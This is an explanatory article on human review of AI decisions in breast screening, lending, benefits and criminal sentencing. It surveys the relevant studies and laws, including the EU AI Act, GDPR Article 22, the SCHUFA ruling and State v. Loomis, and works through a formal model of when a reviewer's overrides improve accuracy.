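# Human review of AI decisions in health, finance and justice

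## What does a human in the loop do?

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks an AI system's output before an organisation acts on it, or keeps watch while the organisation does so. These outputs help decide who gets medical treatment, a loan, an insurance payment, a welfare benefit or release from jail. Many are risk scores, numbers that predict how likely a person is to have a bad outcome such as illness, default or rearrest. Others are recommendations or marks on a medical image. A "human in the loop" is a person who must act on an output, or can change it, before it takes effect.

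Lawmakers often require a human in the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty American government policies require some human involvement. It defines a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in a particular decision, a definition deliberately broad enough to include people who approve everything put in front of them. Review is nominal when it formally exists but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the result.

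### One mammogram, from model to decision

Breast screening illustrates the stages. Britain's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, and two trained readers look at each set of X-ray images. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for tests, further readers arbitrate. Some centres arbitrate every proposed recall. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined what happens when an AI system built by Google replaces the second reader. They took stored images of 50,000 women from two London centres and had 22 readers redo the arbitration, so the study did not affect any woman's care.

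The system takes four images, draws boxes around suspicious areas and gives each box a score. The highest becomes the woman's score. Before the system is used on patients, someone has to choose the threshold above which it recommends recalling a woman. With a lower threshold, more cancers are found but more healthy women are sent for tests. In the study, the developer tuned the threshold on 10,000 other cases from each centre, under rules the research team had agreed. People also decide which images the system may read. In the study, 8.7% of the women were excluded, including those with breast implants, and they would still need two human readers.

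When the system flags a woman and the first human reader does not, her case goes to two arbitrators. They see the system's boxes, the first reader's opinion and often her earlier mammograms, which the system does not analyse. If they send her home, that is an override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The arbitrators overrode the system often, and most of their overrides were correct. They reversed 2,307 of its 3,124 flags on women without cancer, but also 93 flags on women who had cancer or would receive a diagnosis by the end of the next screening round. These mistakes were partly excusable, because in 36 of the 84 such cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the system had not marked it correctly.

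Before arbitration, when a recall by either the first reader or the AI counted, the process correctly cleared 88.2% of the women without cancer. Arbitration raised that to 96.8%, but it also lowered the detection rate for interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening rounds, from 32.4% to 8.8%.

A reader who reviews one image at a time can hardly notice a fault that shows only in the overall numbers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the Google system silently at 12 working sites. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, while the first human readers recalled 4% to 5%. The team changed the threshold after about two weeks.

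People can also intervene after the decision, on appeal, and a benefits office illustrates this better than a hospital. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, when they did not answer, began taking their wages and tax refunds, all without an employee's involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those an employee had reviewed. The two figures come from different cases, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the employees contributed, and a 44% error rate is still very poor. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

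### Who reviews, and at what level

The arbitrators, the loan officer, the insurer's claims doctor and the judge are all case reviewers, who each check an output about one person. One level up, a review board is a standing body that approves a whole AI system, sets conditions on its use, monitors it or withdraws it. An ethics committee works at the same level but usually only advises. Its members have mixed expertise and judge whether a use of AI is acceptable. At the third level, people who are affected by the system or work with it help decide what it does, which researchers call participatory design.

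All three levels appear in the screening studies. A research ethics committee and the screening programme's own advisory committee approved the protocol that Warren and colleagues followed, which is narrower than approving the system for routine use. In Scotland, the preferences of screened women and mammogram readers guided the design of the trial in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). The levels are poor substitutes for one another. An arbitrator who reviews one woman's images can spare her a needless biopsy but cannot change the threshold, which a board can do without seeing those images. The women themselves have some standing to judge how many false alarms are worth one more cancer found.

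Human oversight also varies in how closely the person is tied to each output. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a German programme in which radiologists could choose to read with AI. The radiologist reads first. If she finds nothing and the software rates the images highly suspicious, an alert appears, and she is "in the loop" because she must accept or reject it. The vendor's staff were "on the loop" because they monitored the stream of predictions without approving any of them. Such monitors can spot a fault and have the system corrected, but individual errors may pass in the meantime.

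People are "off the loop" when nobody is in either position. The German team simulated this by assuming that no radiologist read the 56.7% of examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The difference is small, but it represents missed cancers, since radiologists using the AI had found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal.

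### What the review is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. Several are unrelated to accuracy, such as slowing a process down, taking over when the machine fails, or preserving a job. For hospitals, lenders and courts, the most important purposes are fewer errors, less discrimination, respect for the person judged, someone to hold responsible, and public confidence. A review process can serve some of these five purposes well and others badly.

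Fewer errors do not necessarily mean less discrimination. In *Man and Machine*, a survey of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Those who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not. But the advice had a different effect on Black and white defendants at high risk, which a court measuring only accuracy would have missed.

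Respect is harder to define. In one version of the argument, a decision about a person's life is more humane just because a human made it. In a more modest version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, human involvement matters because it lets the person explain her circumstances, hear reasons and contest the result. On that view, a reviewer who never hears from her does little for her dignity, even if the file is accurate.

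People can be held responsible for things they had no real control over. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed that information in tiny type. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers. The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) extends this concern to AI review generally, arguing that human review often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating reviewers.

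Having a human in the loop also makes people more comfortable with AI, according to studies, but there is much less evidence that it reduces the risks. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same treatment-planning software, one automatically and one with doctors checking the plans. Most readers will prefer the hospital with the doctors, but if those doctors cannot tell good plans from bad ones, or have no authority to change them, the patients' extra trust has no basis.

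### Measuring what review adds

The test for the first of these purposes is to compare decisions on the same kind of case made by a human alone, by an AI alone and by a human with AI. Comparing the human with AI to the human alone shows what the AI adds, and comparing it to the AI alone shows what the human adds. A hospital that shows its doctors do better with AI than without it has evidence that the software helps, but it has not yet shown the value of the doctors' review.

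An AI system that finds more cancers than one human reader does not necessarily increase the number found by the full screening process. Kelly and colleagues, with 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women, found that the Google system alone detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, at nearly equal specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Warren and colleagues studied the same version in the full screening process, including arbitration. The process with AI found 49.2% of cancers and the process with two human readers found 48.0%, a difference that chance could explain. The potential gain was in labour, with roughly 40% less reading time if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read.

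Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that in court, a risk score that predicts reoffending well may still be no better than judges, and one that is better than judges may still not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. In the Green and Chen experiment, people did better with the algorithm's advice than without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study is one example of a complete comparison, testing both AI alone and AI with one radiologist against two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) includes this study in its review and reports that the accuracy of AI alone varied widely across studies. A new programme therefore cannot assume the average will hold for its own patients, which is a reason to repeat such comparisons locally.

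Organisations more often report how frequently reviewers agree with the AI, which is easy to count but almost useless as a measure of quality. If 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no outputs are wrong, two reviewers could each override 50 outputs, and so agree with the AI 95% of the time, with very different results. One could correct all 50 errors, while the other could override 50 correct outputs and end with 100 errors.

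Two other rates distinguish the two reviewers. The catch rate, *h*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects. It is 100% for the careful reviewer and zero for the other. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes. It is zero for the careful reviewer and 50 in 950, about 5%, for the other. Whether a given pair of rates makes review worthwhile depends on the AI's own accuracy.

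The override rate is just as hard to interpret in real cases. The Scottish readers dismissed about 96% of the 1,345 extra cases that the AI flagged after normal reading had cleared them, but the 55 women they recalled included 11 with cancers that routine screening had missed. High agreement does not necessarily mean that a tool improves decisions, either. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without it.

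Two opposite habits can produce such figures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Identifying either habit requires knowing which outputs were right.

### When the decision hides the answer

Often nobody can know whether a person was right to override an AI's recommendation, because the decision itself removes the evidence. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, which is called selective labels. Suppose a risk score favours releasing a defendant but the judge detains him. He cannot skip his trial or commit a new crime in the community while he is in jail, so the court's records will never show whether the judge was right. If the judge instead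 releases a defendant whom the score rated dangerous, his conduct afterwards can show whether that was a mistake. Court records can therefore be used to check lenient overrides but not harsh ones.

Lending works the same way. If a loan officer refuses forty applicants whom the model would have approved, none of the forty can default. The officer looks prudent, and the bank's records don't show which applicants would have repaid in full. Wrong dismissals are easier to detect in cancer screening, because a cancer that readers dismiss will often surface within a few years. That is why Warren and colleagues could count the 93 wrong reversals. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists rejected more than half of the 2,233 alerts they saw, but the follow-up was shorter and could not yet show whether those rejections were right.

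Researchers can estimate how detained defendants would have behaved from released defendants with the same age, charge and record, but only by assuming that both groups would have behaved alike. This fails if the judge acted on something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a show of remorse, because the groups then differ in what led to their release or detention. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In general, the data yield only a range of possible answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to release was unrelated to how they would behave, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

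Kleinberg and colleagues partly worked around this problem in a 2018 study of American bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the outcomes of defendants whom only lenient judges released to estimate those of similar defendants whom strict judges jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judge detained, they had to simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions. They also chose bail because the judges in their data could lawfully consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A sentencing judge may depart from a risk score because the crime deserves punishment, and a comparison of predictions would wrongly count that as a mistake.

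## What does the law require of human reviewers?

Lawmakers have mostly required human review without requiring anyone to measure what it adds. Some rules require organisations to have people who can monitor an AI system and overrule it. Others restrict decisions made without real human involvement, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a human reviewer. These restrictions give organisations a reason to set up nominal review, and courts and regulators have had to work out how to tell a real reviewer from someone who only clicks "approve".

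### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which is the hospital, bank or public authority that uses it. Article 14 concerns the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must supply it in a form that enables the overseer to:

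- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

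Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. These requirements cover most of what a nominal reviewer lacks, but they cover time only if "support" includes it.

Neither article requires a person to check every output, so someone "on the loop" could be enough for many systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border authorities.

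The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, eligibility for public benefits, emergency triage, and several uses in policing and the courts. AI in medical devices is usually classed as high-risk under product-safety law instead. A system on the list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it performs only a minor or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, but not if it profiles individuals, as most risk scores do.

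The 2024 text also requires providers to assess what oversight measures their system needs and record the assessment in its technical documentation. Most public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights. A bank could meet these requirements without comparing its loan officers' decisions with those of the model alone.

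### The delay to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. Both were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with an amending law known as the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review places credit assessment and law enforcement in the first group and medical devices in the second. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

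Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a private bank already has a credit model in service on 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Manufacturers can also keep selling units of an older product type as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

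The amendment may also narrow Article 14 for medical devices. It lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where. It cannot use this power to limit the deployer's duties in Article 26. Medical-device law could therefore govern how a hospital's mammogram software supports oversight, but the hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee it.

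A related duty concerning staff's AI literacy has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide or use AI. The same amendment softened this duty, so organisations must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

### When a credit score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and binds hospitals and lenders. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A French law of 1978 had already barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A separate EU directive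 now contains a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

An organisation may take a solely automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It may use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest.

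Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the word "solely". European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency.

A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that only its clients made decisions. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and noted that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It held that the score is itself an automated decision when the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there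 would be a gap in protection, because the agency could deny making a decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Under this ruling, the test is how far the score determines the outcome in practice, even if a bank employee signs the refusal. But the Court gave no figure for what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. Many lenders will fall between a bank whose staff refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off, which is clearly covered, and one that often lends to low scorers after studying their accounts, which probably is not.

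The ruling also makes the agreement rate, a poor measure of quality, possible legal evidence. A lender that follows the score 98% of the time appears to draw strongly on it, but a careful loan officer who reads every file and finds the score nearly always right would produce the same figure. A court would need to know what the officer did with the files to tell the two cases apart.

Article 22 does not make such scores illegal, since an agency can rely on one of the exceptions. But people can use it to get an explanation and have the decision reviewed. In February 2025 the Court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person's data. If they claim a trade secret, they must put the claim before a court or regulator rather than simply refuse to answer.

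Breaches can lead to large fines. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published a summary of a Dutch decision to fine Uber €824,990,000. According to the Dutch regulator, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. Because the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, the case does little to settle how much human review is enough.

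### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

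The larger change is that organisations can now generally take significant decisions without such involvement, provided that they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A lender that uses only financial records can therefore refuse applications automatically and offer human review afterwards, while a hospital or health insurer usually needs explicit consent, or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest, to automate a significant decision.

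The same Act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. A police force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, the rules on automated decisions do not apply if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. On that wording, it would be enough that a person had the chance to intervene, even if they never did.

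What "meaningful" requires is partly up to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Its position predates the Act. In 2019 the ICO was already writing that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not routinely apply it. The fuller test is in draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should:

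- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects the reviewer to meet these criteria in every case, before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions remain automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank uses profiling to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit and has a person look at the case only if the customer objects, which the ICO treats as a solely automated decision. The draft also advises organisations to record how the person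 was involved, which a court would need to tell the careful loan officer from the careless one.

An organisation can easily fail this test while believing it has passed. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of the employers it spoke to about recruitment regarded their automated tools as only decision support, because managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO concluded that in practice the tools were often making the decisions. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every application reads the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The green candidates have had a real review, but the red candidates' rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same would presumably apply to a loan officer who studied only the promising applications.

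The test could still change. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *AdTech 3.0*, a report of 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on the subject as forthcoming. Ministers can also declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

Even in its final form, a test like this would assess the review process, not its results. Reviewers who are trained, have authority and read every file carefully could meet all five criteria and still add more errors than they correct.

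### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new statute, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted at the time that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

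The statute covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. This makes it harder to avoid than a rule limited to solely automated decisions, since a score can materially influence even a conscientious loan officer. California's rules, which also start to bind businesses in January 2027, are narrower and apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

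The law firm Constangy reports in *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* that Colorado's new statute concentrates on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, and drops more demanding parts of the 2024 law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new statute removes the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

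South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it. It places extra duties on companies whose AI is "high-impact", which includes uses in healthcare, loan screening and decisions on eligibility for public services. Under Article 34, companies must arrange for people to manage and supervise high-impact systems. They must also have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically feasible, and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. The article contains much less detail about the supervisor than the European one, and has no equivalent of the EU's list of things an overseer must be able to do. The penalties are modest, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

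### A risk score at sentencing

In American criminal courts the reviewer is a judge and, unlike many other reviewers, already has the authority to reject a risk score. The leading case, *State v. Loomis*, therefore dealt with how far a judge may follow one.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk on all three of its measures of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. He said that he could not test their accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that they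 described groups of offenders and not him personally, and that they took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the assessment, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. A judge who uses the scores must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

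Every presentence report that contains COMPAS scores must also include warnings for the judge, among them that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies suggest they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population. These warnings give the judge reasons to doubt the scores but don't indicate how large the error is or which defendants it affects, so a judge who wanted to correct for it would have to guess.

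The limits are also difficult to enforce. A judge can list independent reasons for a sentence even if the score influenced how the judge saw those reasons, and an appeal court cannot know what the sentence would have been without the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to apply in practice. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

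### How the rules compare

The regimes differ in how closely they specify who must review. In *Loomis*, only the judge can be the reviewer. The AI Act and the ICO's draft let the organisation choose reviewers but require them to have training and authority, while South Korea requires supervision by people without describing them in detail. None of these three requires a particular profession, whereas some American state laws require a clinician to make the decision to deny insurance cover on medical grounds.

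The AI Act requires the broadest powers, since the overseer must be able to stop the whole system as well as reverse a single output. Under the GDPR and its British version, the reviewer must be able to change the decision about one person. *Loomis* limits how far the reviewer may agree with the machine, whereas the others protect the power to disagree.

The timing of review may matter most to the people affected. Under the AI Act, oversight happens while the system is in use. Under the GDPR and the British rules, the special rules for automated decisions don't apply if a person weighs the case before the decision is made. Otherwise, a person usually gets involved only if someone asks. Review on request reaches only those who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it. The Michigan claimants whose fraud questionnaires went to mailboxes they did not check would have had little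 chance to ask for it.

None of these regimes requires an organisation to show that review works by measuring its reviewers' catch rate or false override rate. The AI Act requires documents about oversight measures, South Korea requires documents about safety, and the ICO advises keeping a record of what the reviewer did. Colorado also requires records, but has dropped the annual assessments. The Wisconsin court came closest to asking for evidence when it required that judges be told the score had not been validated locally, but that concerned the accuracy of the score, not of the sentences judges pass with its help.

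## When can a reviewer make an AI system's decisions more accurate?

A reviewer makes an AI system's decisions more accurate only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right decisions that the reviewer could change by mistake. Lawmakers who require human review usually assume that a competent reviewer will improve on the system's decisions.

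### The break-even ratio

Take a yes-or-no decision, and suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. After review, the decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. With a catch rate of *h* and a false override rate of *f*, this gives:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without review, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, which is positive only if:

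*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to override a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the odds that the AI's output is correct.

An AI with 90% accuracy gets 9,000 of 10,000 cases right and 1,000 wrong. A reviewer therefore raises accuracy only if the share of errors they correct is more than nine times the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. A reviewer who corrects half the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs fixes 500 decisions and spoils 450, which raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the reviewer wrongly changes 10% of the correct outputs, they spoil 900 and accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer makes 500 corrections in both cases, so a manager who hears only about the corrections can't tell whether the review improved accuracy.

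The table keeps the catch rate at 50% and varies the AI's accuracy.

| AI accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | *f* must be below | Accuracy after review if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% | 83.8% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% | 90.5% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% | 94.6% |

The same reviewer raises the weakest system's accuracy by almost nine percentage points but lowers the accuracy of the 98% accurate system by almost four. In the 98% accurate system, they correct 100 wrong decisions and make 490 correct ones wrong.

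Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) express the condition more memorably in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the reviewer rightly follows the AI plus the share in which they rightly override it. For yes-or-no decisions, review therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more than half the time when they overrule the AI. If there are several options, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, so only overrides that reach the right answer should count towards *h*.

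People can fall well short of this standard. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI designed to be right in 75% of cases. Participants correctly overrode the AI in 9.7% of all trials and wrongly overrode it in 20.8%. Their catch rate was therefore about 39% and their false override rate about 28%, a ratio of 1.4 when 3 was needed. Their decisions were about 64% accurate, 11 percentage points worse than the AI's own.

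Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications, with explanations. They scored 66.9%, against 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice, because they followed the AI more often. However, they caught fewer of its errors (about 35% against 44%). Anyone who had followed the AI every time would have scored 75%.

### Knowing when to disagree

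In-Mind raises the question of how often doctors who are right 80% of the time could tell when software that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake. If a doctor always substitutes her own answer for the software's, accuracy after review is 80%, no matter how many of the software's mistakes she corrects. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, the two will disagree in 2,600 of 10,000 cases, and the software will be right in 1,800 of those.

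But a reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its decisions if she knows when her own judgment is reliable. Suppose she feels sure in half the cases and is right in 95% of them, while in the other half she is right only 65% of the time. Her average is still 80%. If she overrides the software only when she is sure, she corrects 475 decisions and spoils 225, and accuracy rises to 92.5%.

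Signal detection theory, which is used in psychology, separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to act on a suspicion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. The formula for the ability is *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*h*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*), where *h* is the catch rate, *f* is the false override rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate and a 5% false override rate has a *d′* of about 1.64.

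The same ability can produce different results, depending on how readily the reviewer overrides the system. Under the theory's usual assumptions, this reviewer does best with the 90% system by acting only on stronger suspicions. Their catch rate falls to about 30% and their false override rate to about 1.5%, so they fix 304 decisions and spoil 139, for a net gain of 165, up from 50. With the 98% system, even the best threshold gains only about 5 decisions in 10,000, because a reviewer cautious enough to avoid doing net harm corrects very few errors.

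### Unequal costs and the cost of review

So far every mistake has counted the same, which is rarely true in a hospital or a court. Let *L* be the average harm from an AI error that the reviewer corrects, *S* the average harm from an error the reviewer introduces, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is worth having if:

(1 − *a*)*hL* − *afS* > *c*

If the cost of review is negligible, the ratio *h*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by *S*/*L*.

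Suppose a triage tool marks 10,000 patients as non-urgent and is right about 9,000 of them. A nurse reviews them all, correctly upgrading 500 of the 1,000 urgent patients and needlessly upgrading 900 others. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. But if a needless urgent examination does one unit of harm and leaving an urgent patient to wait does ten, her review prevents 5,000 units of harm and causes 900. The net benefit is 4,100 units, so the review is worthwhile if the resources it uses are valued at less than 0.41 units per patient.

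A reviewer who improves raw accuracy can also do more harm than good if one kind of error is worse than the other. In the mammogram study by Warren and colleagues, the arbitrators correctly dismissed about 25 of the AI's flags for each cancer they dismissed. If one dismissed cancer is worse than 25 needless recalls, those reversals did more harm than good. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher than 25, because a recall might not have found every cancer they dismissed.

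Whether a reviewer improves on the AI also depends on which outcome is measured. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who scored sleep recordings with AI help. They typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual events. But when they reviewed a transparent AI's output as a quality-control step, they often did better than the AI alone on the event counts that matter clinically.

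A reviewer may also be there in case the system fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats handover, where a person takes control, as a less demanding aim than detecting individual errors. In the formula, *a* is an average over time. If a faulty data feed cuts the AI's accuracy to 50% for a week, the ratio the reviewer needs that week falls to 1, and a reviewer who adds nothing in normal weeks could become valuable.

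Any gain in accuracy has to be weighed against the reviewer's time. The reviewer who raised accuracy from 90% to 90.5% added 50 correct decisions per 10,000 reviews, or one for every 200. At five minutes a case, each additional correct decision takes almost 17 hours of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive, because inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate.

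An organisation can save much of this expense by reviewing only the cases where the AI is least reliable. If a system is 98% accurate overall but only 70% accurate in the cases it marks as uncertain, the ratio needed for those cases falls from 49 to 2.3. This works only if the system's uncertainty predicts its errors well, and reviewers will still miss the mistakes the system makes confidently.

### What gives a reviewer an advantage

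A high ratio requires evidence that appears much more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. The simplest source is information the AI did not have. For example, a credit model may reject an applicant because of an unpaid debt, while the loan officer has a court document showing that the debt belongs to someone else. Few correct rejections have such a document, so acting on it produces few false overrides. The officer's impression that the applicant is trustworthy is much weaker evidence, because many people who later default also seem trustworthy.

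*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that this advantage is disappearing. An officer can add context to the single score that a narrow tool produces from a fixed set of data, but a general-purpose system automates the officer's own analysis, so the officer and the system no longer do different jobs. The argument is strongest where the reviewer reads the same file as the AI, and weaker where the reviewer can examine the patient or question the applicant, if the hospital or bank gives them time.

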